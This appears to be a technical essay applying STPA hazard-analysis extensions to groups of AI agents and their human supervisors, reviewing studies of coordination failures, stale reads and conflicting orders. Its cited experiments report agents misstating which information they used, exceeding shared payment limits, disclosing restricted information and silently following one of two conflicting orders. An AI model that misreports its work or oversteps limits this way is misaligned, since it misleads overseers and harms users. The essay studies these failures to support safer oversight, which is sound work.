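The result is encouraging, but a second analysis of a system will often find something the first one missed, whatever method it uses. Kopeikin, who had developed the new method, analyzed the system about five years after Robertson and was looking specifically for coordination problems. A fairer test would have two groups analyze the same system in the same amount of time, one using ordinary STPA and the other using the extension. New causal factors also vary in importance, so a longer list is not necessarily more useful.

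*System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (Bishop, 2024) applies both STPA and STPA-Teaming to an early-stage design. The system links aircraft by laser, which exchanges data more securely and efficiently than existing links but requires a clear line of sight and very precise pointing. The atmosphere can also weaken the beam. Because the aircraft keep moving, they have to coordinate with each other to establish and maintain the link. The analysis tries to prevent mission loss when communication breaks down.

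Bishop found three kinds of scenarios: component failures, errors by individual controllers, and poor coordination between controllers. The third kind is plausible for this system even when the equipment works perfectly. For example, if the beam drifts off target, each aircraft might adjust its aim or course by the full amount needed to restore the link, and the two corrections together would overshoot.

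Because the system was still a concept, Bishop could turn the findings into recommendations for its requirements and architecture. To generate the combinations, an analyst needs only a list of controllers and commands, which a project has long before it has working software. At that early stage, however, the analyst knows least about the contexts in which each combination would be dangerous. Leveson supervised all three theses, so neither application shows how well the method works for analysts outside the group that developed it.

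## Tracing unsafe combinations to flaws in coordination

A list of unsafe combinations shows what to prevent, but not why the controllers would produce them. The first row of the table for the repair agent and the on-call engineer is a good example because the canary experiment ended in that combination. The canary has a faulty image, neither the agent nor the engineer installs the good one, and the next release could send users to the canary (C-1).

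Ordinary STPA offers some help with the causes. Thomas (2017), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, draws a control loop and marks what can go wrong at each point, such as a late sensor reading or a flawed decision. Two of the marked causes involve other controllers: conflicting control actions, and missing or wrong communication with another controller. An analyst using this diagram would probably start with the repair agent's loop and find that the agent may not count the canary as affected. In the engineer's loop, the analyst would find that a deployment with zero copies sets off no alarm. Nobody gives a command, so there are no conflicting commands. Missing communication is a plausible cause but a vague one, and the analyst still has to work out what the agent and the engineer should have told each other and whether a message would have been enough.

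### Johnson's coordination elements

When several controllers make interdependent decisions, safety depends partly on how they coordinate. In the 2017 doctoral thesis *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, Johnson argues that the best available methods gave analysts only limited guidance on coordination. The thesis presents STPA-Coordination, which adds steps to STPA for working out how coordination can lead to unsafe commands. Its guidance consists of four cases of flawed coordination and nine coordination elements.

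*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* follows the four steps of STPA and adds coordination to them. The analyst includes hazards related to coordination in the first step, looks for unsafe commands under each of the nine elements in the third, and derives design constraints from the loss scenarios in the fourth. The analysis therefore considers coordination well before the search for causes, which is the stage where ordinary STPA has its two prompts about other controllers.

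The elements include authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding. The table explains these five and applies them to the faulty canary.

| Element | What it requires | Why the canary might stay faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Controllers know who decides and whose orders are binding | The repair agent and the engineer may both set the image, but neither has to |
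| Communication | Controllers exchange the information their decisions depend on | The release agent never announces the new canary |
| Feedback | Controllers learn the results of each other's actions | The engineer sees that the repair has finished, but not which image each deployment is running |
| Predictability | Controllers can anticipate what the others will do | The engineer expects the repair agent to check new deployments, but it only works through its original list |
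| Common understanding | Controllers interpret the task and the situation in the same way | To the engineer, "every affected deployment" includes copies of geo; the agent leaves them out |

In *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) stress that coordination differs from communication. Suppose the repair agent promptly reports that it has repaired every affected deployment, and the engineer reads the report. Communication has worked, but because they mean different things by "affected", the engineer is now less likely to look at the canary. An analyst who identified the flaw only as "missing communication" might recommend this same report.

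### Unmanned aircraft and the Patriot missile

Johnson first tested the method on a current problem that already had an official functional hazard analysis, the integration of unmanned aircraft into military and civil flight operations. In this kind of analysis, engineers list what a system has to do and work out what happens if it loses each function or performs it wrongly. Johnson reports that STPA-Coordination gave additional insight into hazardous coordination scenarios and produced further recommendations.

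Johnson made the same extension to CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP), the accident-investigation counterpart of STPA. The second test applied the extended method to a 2003 friendly-fire accident in Iraq involving Patriot, an American missile system that can shoot down both aircraft and ballistic missiles.

Patriot batteries were involved in several such incidents that spring. According to SpaceNews, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado in March and killed the two men aboard. Two days later a battery locked on to an American F-16, and the following week a missile struck a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley, in a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, says 18% of Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft. With two aircraft shot down, that implies only about eleven engagements.

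A panel commissioned by the Pentagon to examine the incidents found that the crowded skies over Iraq made it difficult to distinguish ballistic missiles from aircraft, since the coalition launched about 41,000 sorties in 30 days. Somebody in a coalition normally knows where its own aircraft are, so the problem involves getting that knowledge to the missile crew before it fires, as well as sensors. This is presumably why the case suited a study of coordination.

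Johnson compared the results with the official investigation reports and found that the extended method helped identify influences on the accident and generate recommendations. In the thesis, Johnson describes the results of both tests as promising and says they suggest that the method is useful.

Both comparisons used official analyses as the baseline. An ordinary STPA or CAST might also have found more than those did, so the comparisons cannot isolate what the coordination elements add. A better baseline was feasible. McCarthy's *A system theoretic safety analysis of friendly fire prevention* used STAMP to analyse the Tornado accident. Comparing an analysis like that with one made using the extension would come closer to measuring what the extension adds.

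Later applications of the method produced a lot of material. Pennington, in *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach*, applied it to an uncrewed wingman and listed 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, which led to 83 design considerations. Matarazzo (2025), in *Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination*, derived 139 design constraints for an autonomous space system from one vertical relationship, in which a higher controller and a lower one coordinate. A cluster with four controllers has six possible pairs, so a full analysis could easily produce more constraints than a small company is likely to read.

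The work also takes time. Pennington and colleagues logged 54 hours modeling a wingman analysis in engineering software, and noted that the later steps required more creativity and knowledge of the system. Johnson co-wrote that paper and supervised Matarazzo's thesis, so these applications are not independent tests either.

### Drone operators in Norway

*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (2026) describes an application of the method by a different organisation, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which runs a five-day course for people who operate small groups of surveillance drones. Trainees spend a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days flying. They take turns as mission operator, who assigns tasks and studies the scene, and vehicle operator, who handles launches, landings and batteries. Together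 they manage up to three drones, which can avoid collisions and land by themselves.

The researchers collected voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings. They concentrated on two sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts cut one session short, and the other took place in poor visibility under low cloud.

Trainees sometimes mistook an order for a suggestion from a colleague, or the reverse, especially when they were swapping roles, and this delayed tasks. Automatic alerts such as "new detection" worked, but occasionally came so fast that operators missed information or reacted late. The drones' emergency procedures also worked reliably when a radio link failed or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensor a drone would prioritize and whether it would continue its task.

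The researchers assigned the first problem to authority, the second to communication and feedback, and the third to predictability and common understanding. In an invented example of the first problem, the vehicle operator says that drone 2 has a low battery and needs to come back. The mission operator takes this as information rather than an instruction and leaves the drone tracking a vehicle. In a hazard analysis, the unsafe command is "the mission operator continues the tracking task too long when the battery is nearly empty", and the unclear status of the vehicle operator's message belongs in the loss scenario.

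The researchers' recommendations closely follow their observations. The operators' screens should show each task's status and who has authority over it, and the software should filter alerts and rank them by importance. Training should include scenarios with adversaries that change their behaviour. The researchers also recommend strengthening the software that brings drones to safety in an emergency.

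The finding that hazards often involved several elements at once is more interesting than the flood of alerts, which instructors could probably have noticed without any special method. For instance, a clearer order does not help an operator who misses it among the alerts. The paper says that its constraints and training measures directly improved operators' predictability and clarity about authority, but it reports no measurements of this. It also says the analysis is more complete than an ad hoc one could be, without carrying out an ad hoc one for comparison.

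### The causal search in STPA-Teaming

In Kopeikin's STPA-Teaming, the analyst starts with an unsafe combination and works backwards to its causes, whereas Johnson's analyst examines how controllers coordinate and works out which unsafe commands could result. Kopeikin's search has four steps, called possible internal control, internal factors, collaborative factors and other factors. The third step uses the nine dynamics from the control structure, such as shared authority and dynamic membership. For the faulty canary, a simplified search could run as follows.

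| Step | What the analyst looks for | Why the canary might stay faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Possible internal control | Ways the controllers' decisions could add up to the combination | Each leaves the repair to the other, or both think there is nothing to repair |
| Internal factors | Causes within one controller | The repair agent classifies the canary as somebody else's work, or the engineer is busy with another fault |
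| Collaborative factors | Flaws in how the controllers work together | The agent hands geo over to the engineer after two failed repairs but does not mention the canary, or a helper finds the canary and shuts down before reporting it |
| Other factors | Remaining causes, such as faulty equipment | The shared log is out of service, or the cluster returns an incomplete list of deployments |

Both methods show that nobody is required to repair the canary and that the controllers lack a shared view of the facts. Johnson calls such a shared view "common understanding", and Kopeikin calls a similar dynamic "cognitive alignment".

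The differences come from what each list contains. The coordination elements are conditions for good coordination, so going through them helps an analyst notice what is missing. Considering predictability, for example, revealed the engineer's mistaken expectation that the agent would check new deployments, which none of the nine dynamics points to as directly. The dynamics describe how a team works and changes, which directs attention to moments of change. Using them revealed the incomplete handover and the helper that shut down too early. An analyst could also have found the handover under "authority", but only by first thinking of authority as something that can be transferred.

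One small example cannot show which method finds more. The dynamics seem the better place to begin when AI agents start helpers and hand over tasks. The coordination elements could then be a second check, particularly for unwritten assumptions.

The causes are worth separating because they need different remedies. If the repair agent misclassifies the canary, a better language model or a clearer instruction might help. Neither would help if the handover leaves out the canary, because the engineer would still not know about it. If the log is out of service, the company needs a backup.

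### Failure modes in groups of AI agents

STPA's extensions grew out of work on aircraft and their crews, so their lists of causes may omit some that are specific to language models. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, describes six ways in which groups of language-model agents can fail. It considers only agents controlled by a single organisation, and its central premise is that agents that are safe individually can still be unsafe as a group. The examples in the last column are invented.

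| Failure mode | What happens | Example on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's erratic errors spread through the others and grow | The repair agent names the wrong image as good, and every helper installs it |
| Communication failures between agents | Agents misinterpret messages, lose information or get stuck in loops | The agents keep asking each other to confirm a repair |
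| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models share the same weaknesses | Both agents overlook deployments with zero copies |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently | A checking agent accepts the repair agent's report without looking at the canary |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent makes wrong assumptions about what others know, want or will do | The release agent assumes the repair agent will hear about the canary |
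| Mixed motives | Agents pursue sensible goals of their own, with a poor result overall | The release agent aims for speed and the repair agent for stability, so they undo each other's changes |

Most of these fit the two methods well. "Deficient theory of mind" is close to what STPA calls an error in the process model, specifically in the part that covers other controllers. Johnson's list has a separate element for communication failures. Conformity bias is a little harder to place, because the checking agent has the right role and a working channel but does not use them to form its own judgement.

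Monoculture collapse, in which agents built on the same model fail in the same way, fits this kind of analysis worst. It can happen even if the agents never exchange a message or touch the same deployment, so an analyst who looks for flaws in their interaction may find none. The analyst would list the cause under Kopeikin's internal factors, once for each agent, and would have to notice that the two entries have the same source. Adding a second agent to check the first is a common remedy, but it gives a company less protection than it expects if both agents run on the same model.

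Reid and colleagues mostly leave out human participants and deliberate deception by agents. Their list therefore supplements the two STPA extensions but does not cover, for example, the handover between an agent and an engineer.

### Measuring interaction failures

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, used simulated office work to test how readily such failures occur, which neither a list of failure modes nor a hazard analysis shows. They count a broken rule as an interaction failure only if the record of the run shows where the agents' roles met, how that contributed to the problem, and that the rule was broken, with specific steps supporting each link. This method traces outcomes to causes much as an STPA analyst does, but after the event.

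Ma and colleagues described 13 risks and built simulations for five of them. They ran each simulation with ten language models and analysed 1,158 runs, including 138 for supplementary tests.

| Simulated work | What went wrong | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Several service agents compensate the same customer | Payments that each agent was allowed to make exceeded a shared limit | 47 of 60 runs |
| A reviewer investigates the cause of an incident | The reviewer wrongly blamed a supplier after a powerful vice-president had done so | 20% of 120 runs, against 1.7% when an intern made the same claim |
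| A discount request passes through several records before an email goes to the customer | The email misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval | 38 of 150 runs |
| An agent asks a specialist agent for information on a user's behalf | The user received information they had no right to see | 70 of 90 runs |
| A contract goes to one of several reviewers | It did not go to the reviewer with the necessary policy documents | 149 of 240 runs |

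The compensation case is a nearly pure example of an unsafe combination. Each payment is within the paying agent's limit, so an analyst using a context table for one agent would mark it as harmless unless the table included earlier payments to the customer as a variable. The agents could look up those payments, but under stronger pressure to perform, they checked less often and paid out more.

A statement can change meaning as it passes from one step to the next. In one run of the discount case, a finance manager said in a meeting that he was personally inclined to support an 18% discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. A summary left out that qualification, the customer database then listed the request as reviewed, and the email told the customer that the discount was approved. In 60 of the 96 cases where a handoff introduced incorrect information, later steps in the workflow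 caught it before it reached the customer.

In the information case, the specialist agent had a channel for asking what the user was allowed to see, but never used it for that purpose in 90 runs. A diagram of the system's control structure would show this channel, so an analyst looking for missing channels would find nothing to correct. The agent that passed on the specialist's answers also provided little protection, forwarding 70 of the 73 improper disclosures.

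Choosing a better model would not have solved all five problems. No model was the safest in every simulation, and a model's rank in one was a poor predictor of its rank in another. This supports the view that the causes lie partly in how the work is organised, although the models did differ. In the compensation case, for example, the rate ranged from a third of runs to all runs, depending on the model.

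Ma and colleagues designed the simulations to bring out these problems, so the percentages don't predict how often real companies will have them. The experiments are more informative about causes, because an STPA analyst can only argue that time pressure might lead to a bad handover, whereas an experimenter can remove the time pressure and rerun the task. Removing it in the contract case reduced misrouting and improved detection of the decisive clause more than any other change they tested. They also tried to separate the vice-president's title from his power over the reviewer. Power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points and the title did not raise it, but with only 48 runs the effect of power could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

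Ma and colleagues also had an AI agent do the tracing. This auditor received the records of 100 runs, 44 of which contained one of the failures under study, and it identified all 44. The same model found 43 when given a plain request, so the auditor's more elaborate procedure hardly improved detection. It did make the findings easier to check, because the cited evidence pointed to actual steps in the record in 80 of 81 findings, compared with 42 of 87 for the plain request. The auditor also reported problems in 33 of the 56 other runs. Some of these were probably real faults of another kind, but someone has to review them to find out.

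Other agents then changed the workflows based on the auditor's findings. In the information case, the repair attached the user's permissions to the request, so the specialist no longer had to ask about them. Ma and colleagues tested each of the five repairs in 20 new runs with a single model. The original failure occurred in 3 of the 100 runs, all in the discount case. This is convincing evidence that the compensation-limit repair worked, since all ten models had exceeded the limit in at least a third of their earlier runs. The evidence is weaker for the incident-review repair, because four of the ten models had never wrongly blamed the supplier.

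The auditor reported 30 further problems in the repaired workflows. Ma and colleagues classified 14 as related interaction risks, 14 as operational failures and 2 as unconfirmed leads. Nine of the 30 came from the compensation case, where every total now stayed within the limit. A repair can evidently fix one cause and leave others in place, so the analyst has to search the repaired system again.

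## How AI agents come to act on outdated beliefs

The release agent had read geo's image correctly before it built the bad canary, but the image changed after the read. A conventional program can also act on a stale read, as the slow Enactor did at AWS, but that case involved unusually long delays. AI agents normally take seconds or minutes between reading and acting.

### The context as a process model

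Most of an AI agent's process model is its context, the text that its language model receives at each step. Lyu and colleagues describe this text as append-only, meaning that each step adds to the end and leaves the rest unchanged. This lets the computer reuse its earlier work on the text. If an agent reads a value and another controller then changes it, the old value stays in the context at every later step. Only a new read or a message about the change can correct the process model. Even then, the old value remains earlier in the text, so the model has to rely on the later one.

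Many conventional controllers refresh their process models on a fixed schedule. The Mars lander's software, for example, read its leg sensors 100 times a second. Unless somebody builds such a schedule for an AI agent, the agent gets new information only when its underlying AI model requests a new reading.

In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) measured how often agents refer to shared information without a fresh read. Four agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, worked on programming problems and kept their shared information in separate entries called shards. Of 128,622 references to a shard, 73.9% came without a fresh read. Khan defines "fresh" inconsistently, in one passage as a read in the same step and in another as a read at any point in the session. The first definition fits the other results better, because in a later run of the same task the agents had, at some point in the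 session, fetched nearly all the shards they reported using. Under that definition, an agent that read a shard at step 5 and used it from memory at step 12 would be using it without a fresh read.

### Slow inference and wide reading

*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many failures in groups of AI agents are concurrency problems, which arise when several agents work on the same things at the same time. Its main reason is that inference, the process by which a model produces its output, takes seconds to minutes, while a simple tool call takes milliseconds. Other agents can therefore change a file several times while one agent is still working out what to do with it.

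Suppose other controllers change a file at random times, once every ten minutes on average. The probability that the file changes within *t* seconds of a read is 1 − e^(−*t*/600). This is about 1 in 60,000 for a program that acts 10 milliseconds after the read, and almost 10% for an agent that acts a minute after it.

Agents also search entire code repositories and list everything in a section of a cluster before they start work, according to Lyu and colleagues. If an agent reads 20 files that each change independently at this rate, the probability that at least one is out of date after a minute rises to 86%.

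Most such changes are harmless. For example, if another agent adds a line to a log that the first agent has read, the first agent's plan probably doesn't depend on the new line. The hard part for an analyst is working out which of the many values in the context a command relies on.

### Four anomalies

Yang and colleagues describe four ways in which agents working at the same time can go wrong, with examples from shared code, message systems and games such as Minecraft. The table restates each one for the server cluster and adds the mistaken belief behind it.

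| Anomaly | Example on the cluster | The wrong belief | Why feedback did not correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale read | The release agent reads geo's image, the repair agent replaces it, and the release agent builds a canary from the old value | geo still runs the image the agent read | The reading was correct, but no update followed |
| Lost update | Both agents read the file that lists good images. Each adds an entry and saves the whole file, so the second save erases the first entry | The second agent believes the file has not changed; the first believes its entry is still there | Both saves succeed, so neither agent sees a conflict |
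| Stale correction | The repair agent announces which image to install. The release agent corrects it, but a helper has already started on the original plan | The original plan is still in force | The correction arrives too late |
| Divergence between messages and actions | The repair agent reports that geo will run the good image. A helper then changes geo again, and the release agent acts on the report | geo is in the state that the message describes | The agent relied on a report instead of reading the cluster |

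The stale correction is an error about the other controllers' intentions, whereas the other three are errors about the process. Yang and colleagues still treat it as a kind of stale read, because in their model the shared environment includes anything that other agents can change, including an agent's mailbox. The helper read its mailbox, someone else then wrote to it, and the helper acted on what it had read earlier.

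A hazard analyst still has reason to keep the four cases separate despite this simplification, because checking again before acting helps more in some than in others. The release agent can discover a stale read by checking geo again. The helper can check its mailbox again and still find nothing, because the correction is still in transit. In the lost update, checking again before saving the file doesn't help the first agent, because its entry disappears only after the save.

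### Structural race conditions

Khan gives a formal definition of one of these faults that a program can check from a log of reads and writes. Each shard has a version number *v*, which goes up by one with every accepted change. The history of a shard *s* contains a structural race condition if and only if two agents, αᵢ and αⱼ, do the following:

1. Both read *s* at version *v*.
2. They generate changes δᵢ and δⱼ.
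3. Both commit their changes to *s* as changes to version *v*, with no new read after the first commit.

The definition of a race condition does not depend on the content of the changes, so two changes can count as one even if they are compatible. An earlier draft defined the fault by its bad outcome, but reviewers objected that nobody could say precisely which outcomes were acceptable, and the stricter definition replaced it.

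The definition is also narrower than Khan's use of the term. It covers lost updates, in which both agents write to the same shard, but excludes cases in which an agent reads one shard and writes to another. Khan's opening example is one of the excluded cases. Two agents read that a project uses the database PostgreSQL, a third switches it to SQLite, and the first two then write a migration script and tests for the wrong database. The definition also excludes the bad canary, because the two agents never wrote to the same deployment.

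One of Khan's experiments measures this second kind of fault. Four GPT-4o-mini agents designed a data pipeline, each writing one of its four components and reading all of them. A counter on the server recorded whether any other component had changed since the agent read it. When the server accepted every write, 590 of 639 writes (92%) relied on at least one outdated component. When it refused such writes and made the agents read again, none of the 638 accepted writes did.

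The 92% rate is a poor guide to how often this happens elsewhere. The rate was almost the same in all eight subject areas, from healthcare to gaming, and Khan attributes this to the design of the experiment. Four agents were all rewriting their own components and reading everyone else's, so at least one agent nearly always had outdated information.

Outdated information did not always cause harm. In a different experiment with one shard per agent, a GPT-4o-mini judge rated the results of all 600 runs as coherent, whether or not the server enforced fresh reads. In another, all four agents edited a single shard. When one agent worked from an old copy, the judge found a corrupted result in 29% of runs, compared with 41% when every agent kept its information current. Khan attributes the difference to the up-to-date agents all trying to fix the same thing while the outdated one worked on something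 else. Nobody had checked this judge against human ratings, so the percentages are uncertain. But the result fits STPA's distinction between the cause of a command and the context that makes it unsafe.

### Asking an agent what it relied on

An engineer who investigates a bad command by asking the agent which information it used may get an unreliable answer. Khan had a GPT-4o-mini agent list the shards it had used at every step. Two stronger language models judged a sample of 400 cases and found that about 32% of the claimed uses were not genuine. A human annotator put the figure at 49%.

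These rates concern what the agent used, since the server's log already shows what it fetched. They are fairly rough, because the human and the main model judge both gave a clear yes or no in only 93 of the 400 cases. They also count only false claims. The opposite error, relying on a value but leaving it off the list, would be more dangerous for an analyst because nobody would think to check whether that value was out of date.

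### How common such failures are

The best-known figures come from MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), they derived 14 failure modes from 150 records of agent runs with the help of expert annotators, who agreed closely (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The full dataset covers seven software frameworks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the dataset contains 1,642 records and that a language model assigned the failure labels.

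The 14 modes fall into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports their shares as 41.8% for specification issues, 36.9% for misalignment between agents and 21.3% for task verification. It attributes them to an analysis of just over 200 records, so they probably come from an early version of the dataset, not the full 1,642 records.

Yang and colleagues support their argument with the 36.9% and two figures from Silo-Bench, a 2026 test of how groups of agents coordinate. Agents submitted an answer too early in 37.2% of Silo-Bench's failures and failed to reach a consensus in 29.9%, for a total of 67.1%. The third column below lists the causes that Yang and colleagues assign, and the last column gives an alternative for each.

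| Failure | Share of failures | Cause according to Yang and colleagues | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment between agents (MAST) | 36.9% | Stale reads and inconsistent state | An agent ignores a message it has received |
| Answer submitted too early (Silo-Bench) | 37.2% | Nothing made the agents wait for each other | An agent wrongly thinks it has enough information |
| No consensus (Silo-Bench) | 29.9% | Agents held conflicting states at the same time | Agents have the same facts and interpret them differently |

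Three of the five people who wrote the position paper also appear to have co-written Silo-Bench. So they probably know its data well, but the benchmark offers the paper little independent support.

Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Geng and Neubig that compared two ways for coding agents to work on the same software. Agents that shared one working copy scored 55.5%, slightly below a single agent's 57.2%. Agents that each had a separate copy, with a check when their work was merged, scored 63.3%. Some of this 7.8-point gain over the shared copy may come from the extra check. The gain is less than a fifth of the 44.5 points by which agents sharing a copy fell short of a perfect score. Agents with separate copies can still read outdated information, but most of their remaining failures probably had other causes.

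### Are these really concurrency faults?

The MAST figure is the weakest part of the case. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists several of the failure modes that MAST counts as misalignment between agents, including withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, drifting from the task, and acting against one's own reasoning. Withheld information can leave another agent with an outdated belief. But an agent working alone can also drift from its task or act against its own reasoning, so stale reads cannot account for all of the 36.9%.

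Cemri and colleagues drew a different conclusion from their own data. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes them comparing these systems to human organisations, which can fail badly under a flawed structure even if every member is capable. They agree with Yang and colleagues that better models alone will not solve the problem, but they blame how the work is organised, of which timing is at most one part.

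Some failures of the kinds that MAST describes also occur when agents take turns. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the group settled on a confident answer. Rereading the values would not have helped, because none had gone out of date.

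Poor checking may matter more generally. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's categories to runs by three more recent models. Of these categories, incorrect verification best distinguished failed runs from successful ones.

| Model | Incorrect verification in failed runs | In successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

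Needless repetition of steps, by contrast, was common in both failed (71%) and successful (59%) runs with Gemini-3-Flash, which suggests that a failure mode can be frequent without deciding the outcome. The verification figures don't rule out concurrency as a cause, though, because an agent that failed to check a result may also have acted on a stale read.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) presents a newer taxonomy of failures among agents that each keep their own private information. It observes that MAST's systems shared a workspace and a central program that directed the agents. MAST could therefore hardly have recorded some of the failures in the newer taxonomy, such as when an agent has a capability that the other agents never discover. This gap in what the agents know about each other would exist even if nothing ever changed.

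Yang and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They restrict their claim to agents that share information which can change, and say that other systems may suffer more from poor reasoning, planning or communication. They also say that current benchmarks cannot separate failures caused by a lack of ability from those caused by concurrency. If so, the benchmark figures in their table cannot show how many failures were due to concurrency.

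A direct test of whether timing causes a failure is to have the same agents do the same tasks twice, once simultaneously and once in turn. If the failure disappears when they take turns, timing was at least part of the cause. Lyu and colleagues did this in 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, running ten pairs of tasks ten times under each arrangement. Agents working simultaneously without coordination succeeded in 13% of runs. When they were notified of relevant changes, their success rate rose to within about 5 percentage points of the rate for taking turns. The agents were able to do the tasks, so poor planning cannot explain most of the failures in the uncoordinated runs.

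This is good evidence that concurrency can cause such failures, but it does not show how often, because the pairs were designed to conflict. In the original benchmarks, tasks never compete for the same object.

A company could run the same comparison on its own agents, using their ordinary work instead of tasks designed to clash. It would need to repeat each task several times, because a language model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next for reasons unrelated to timing. Yang and colleagues propose varying how much the agents' work overlaps. If the failure rate rises with the overlap, that would suggest concurrency is causing failures. If the rate stays the same, the agents may instead need better instructions, better checks or a better model.

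## Conflicting orders, late approvals and overrides by human supervisors

Even an agent with up-to-date information can receive conflicting orders. On the cluster, the release agent takes orders from both supervisors. Suppose the on-call engineer freezes changes because she is testing geo by hand. A minute later the release manager, unaware of the test, approves the release that will send users to geo's canary. Both orders are reasonable, but the agent can't obey both, and the table of who may command what doesn't rank them.

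### Which order an agent follows

Developers train language models mostly on conversations with a single user. When several people give an agent orders, the software around the model may combine their orders into one user message, with a name before each order. The text is then the model's only evidence of who gave each order.

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how 26 models handle conflicting requests. In one test, simulated employees with authority levels from 1 to 10 send requests to the same agent. For example, a chief executive might order the agent to stop developing a new model while an engineer asks it to continue. The agent receives all the requests at once, lists the ones it accepts and then carries them out. When requests conflict, the one from the person with higher authority takes priority, and the company's interests come before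 personal side requests.

The score for choosing requests is twice the number of requests an agent correctly accepted, divided by the number it accepted plus the number it should have accepted. If an agent should accept two requests and accepts both, plus one it should have rejected, it scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 2), or 80%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 96.9%. Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5%, but GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 74.4%.

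Conflicts also made the models worse at carrying out requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 94.2% when the requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy dropped from 86% to 62%.

Refusing more orders would not necessarily make an agent safer, because refusing a legitimate freeze order is not a safe mistake. In another test, where the agent guarded confidential information such as salaries, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9% for protecting the information but only 60.4% for helping people entitled to it.

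Yang and colleagues gave the agent a ranking and measured how well the agent applied it. The engineer and the release manager have no such ranking. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tests a situation closer to theirs, using a set of 1,080 small tasks called WHOWINS. Each task has up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together, such as five ways to capitalise a field name. The instructions come from the operator who deploys the agent, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note.

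Laddha and colleagues kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied its position in the input, its role (the technical channel that carries it) and its label (a line of text that names its source). They collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and used ordinary code to check which instruction each reply followed. The table gives the range across the models in each family, counting only replies that followed one of the instructions.

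| Conflict between two instructions | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first one wins when both are in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| The first one wins when each has its own message | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| The operator's instruction wins when it comes first, in the system message | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

Developers normally put an operator's standing rules in the system message, but in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the operator's instruction over a conflicting one less often when it was there than when the same labelled text came at the start of a user message. The difference was between 6 and 49 percentage points and appeared in every model, with its reasoning mode on or off. Some of it may be due to the tool descriptions, which sit beside the operator's instruction in the system message.

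If these results carry over to the cluster, whether the release agent follows the engineer's freeze could depend on how the software delivers orders, which neither supervisor controls. If the software collects new orders and sends them in one message, the agent would probably follow the freeze, which comes first. If the software forwards each order separately, an agent built on Qwen 3 would more often follow the later one, the release manager's approval. The analyst should therefore draw the software that delivers the orders as a separate box in the control structure.

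The agent would also be unlikely to mention the conflict. A search for typical phrases found that at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged the disagreement or hedged. The engineer could keep testing geo, believing her freeze was in force.

This is still an extrapolation, because WHOWINS covers only open-weight models, and commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Sol may behave differently. Most of its instructions are a single line, and none of its conflicts is between two human supervisors. Laddha and colleagues also found that a stated priority rule helps, but not reliably enough to solve the problem.

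### Approvals that come too late

Approval is meant to give a person the final decision, but the quality of that decision depends on the time and information available. In *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Elias Johnson (not the Johnson who developed STPA-Coordination), Kopeikin and colleagues (2021) applied ordinary STPA to a drone fleet like the one in the earlier discussion of orderings, where a fleet controller proposes plans and one operator approves or denies them. The paper cites early studies in which one person could directly control four or five vehicles but supervise about twelve.

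"Approve" can be unsafe in three ways. The operator may withhold it from a good plan, give it to a bad one, or give it so late that a good plan has become a bad one. Johnson and colleagues describe several causes of a late approval:

- A plan becomes urgent while it waits for the operator, and nothing alerts the operator to the change.
- Frequent revisions by the fleet controller keep the operator in endless review, as in the earlier example.
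- The operator approves in good time, but the plan goes out of date before the drones carry it out. The operator may have approved it far in advance, for example, or interference may have delayed the order to the drones.

Even a fast and careful operator can get stuck in the endless review described in the second case. Suppose a review takes *r* minutes, the plan changes at random times, on average every *T* minutes, and the operator starts again after each change. The average time to complete a review is then *T*(e^(*r*/*T*) − 1). For a three-minute review, this is about 3.5 minutes if the plan changes every ten minutes on average, but 19 minutes if it changes every minute on average. If the changes come at exactly one-minute intervals, the operator never finishes. An operator in that position may eventually approve a plan without reading it properly, and that approval may be wrong.

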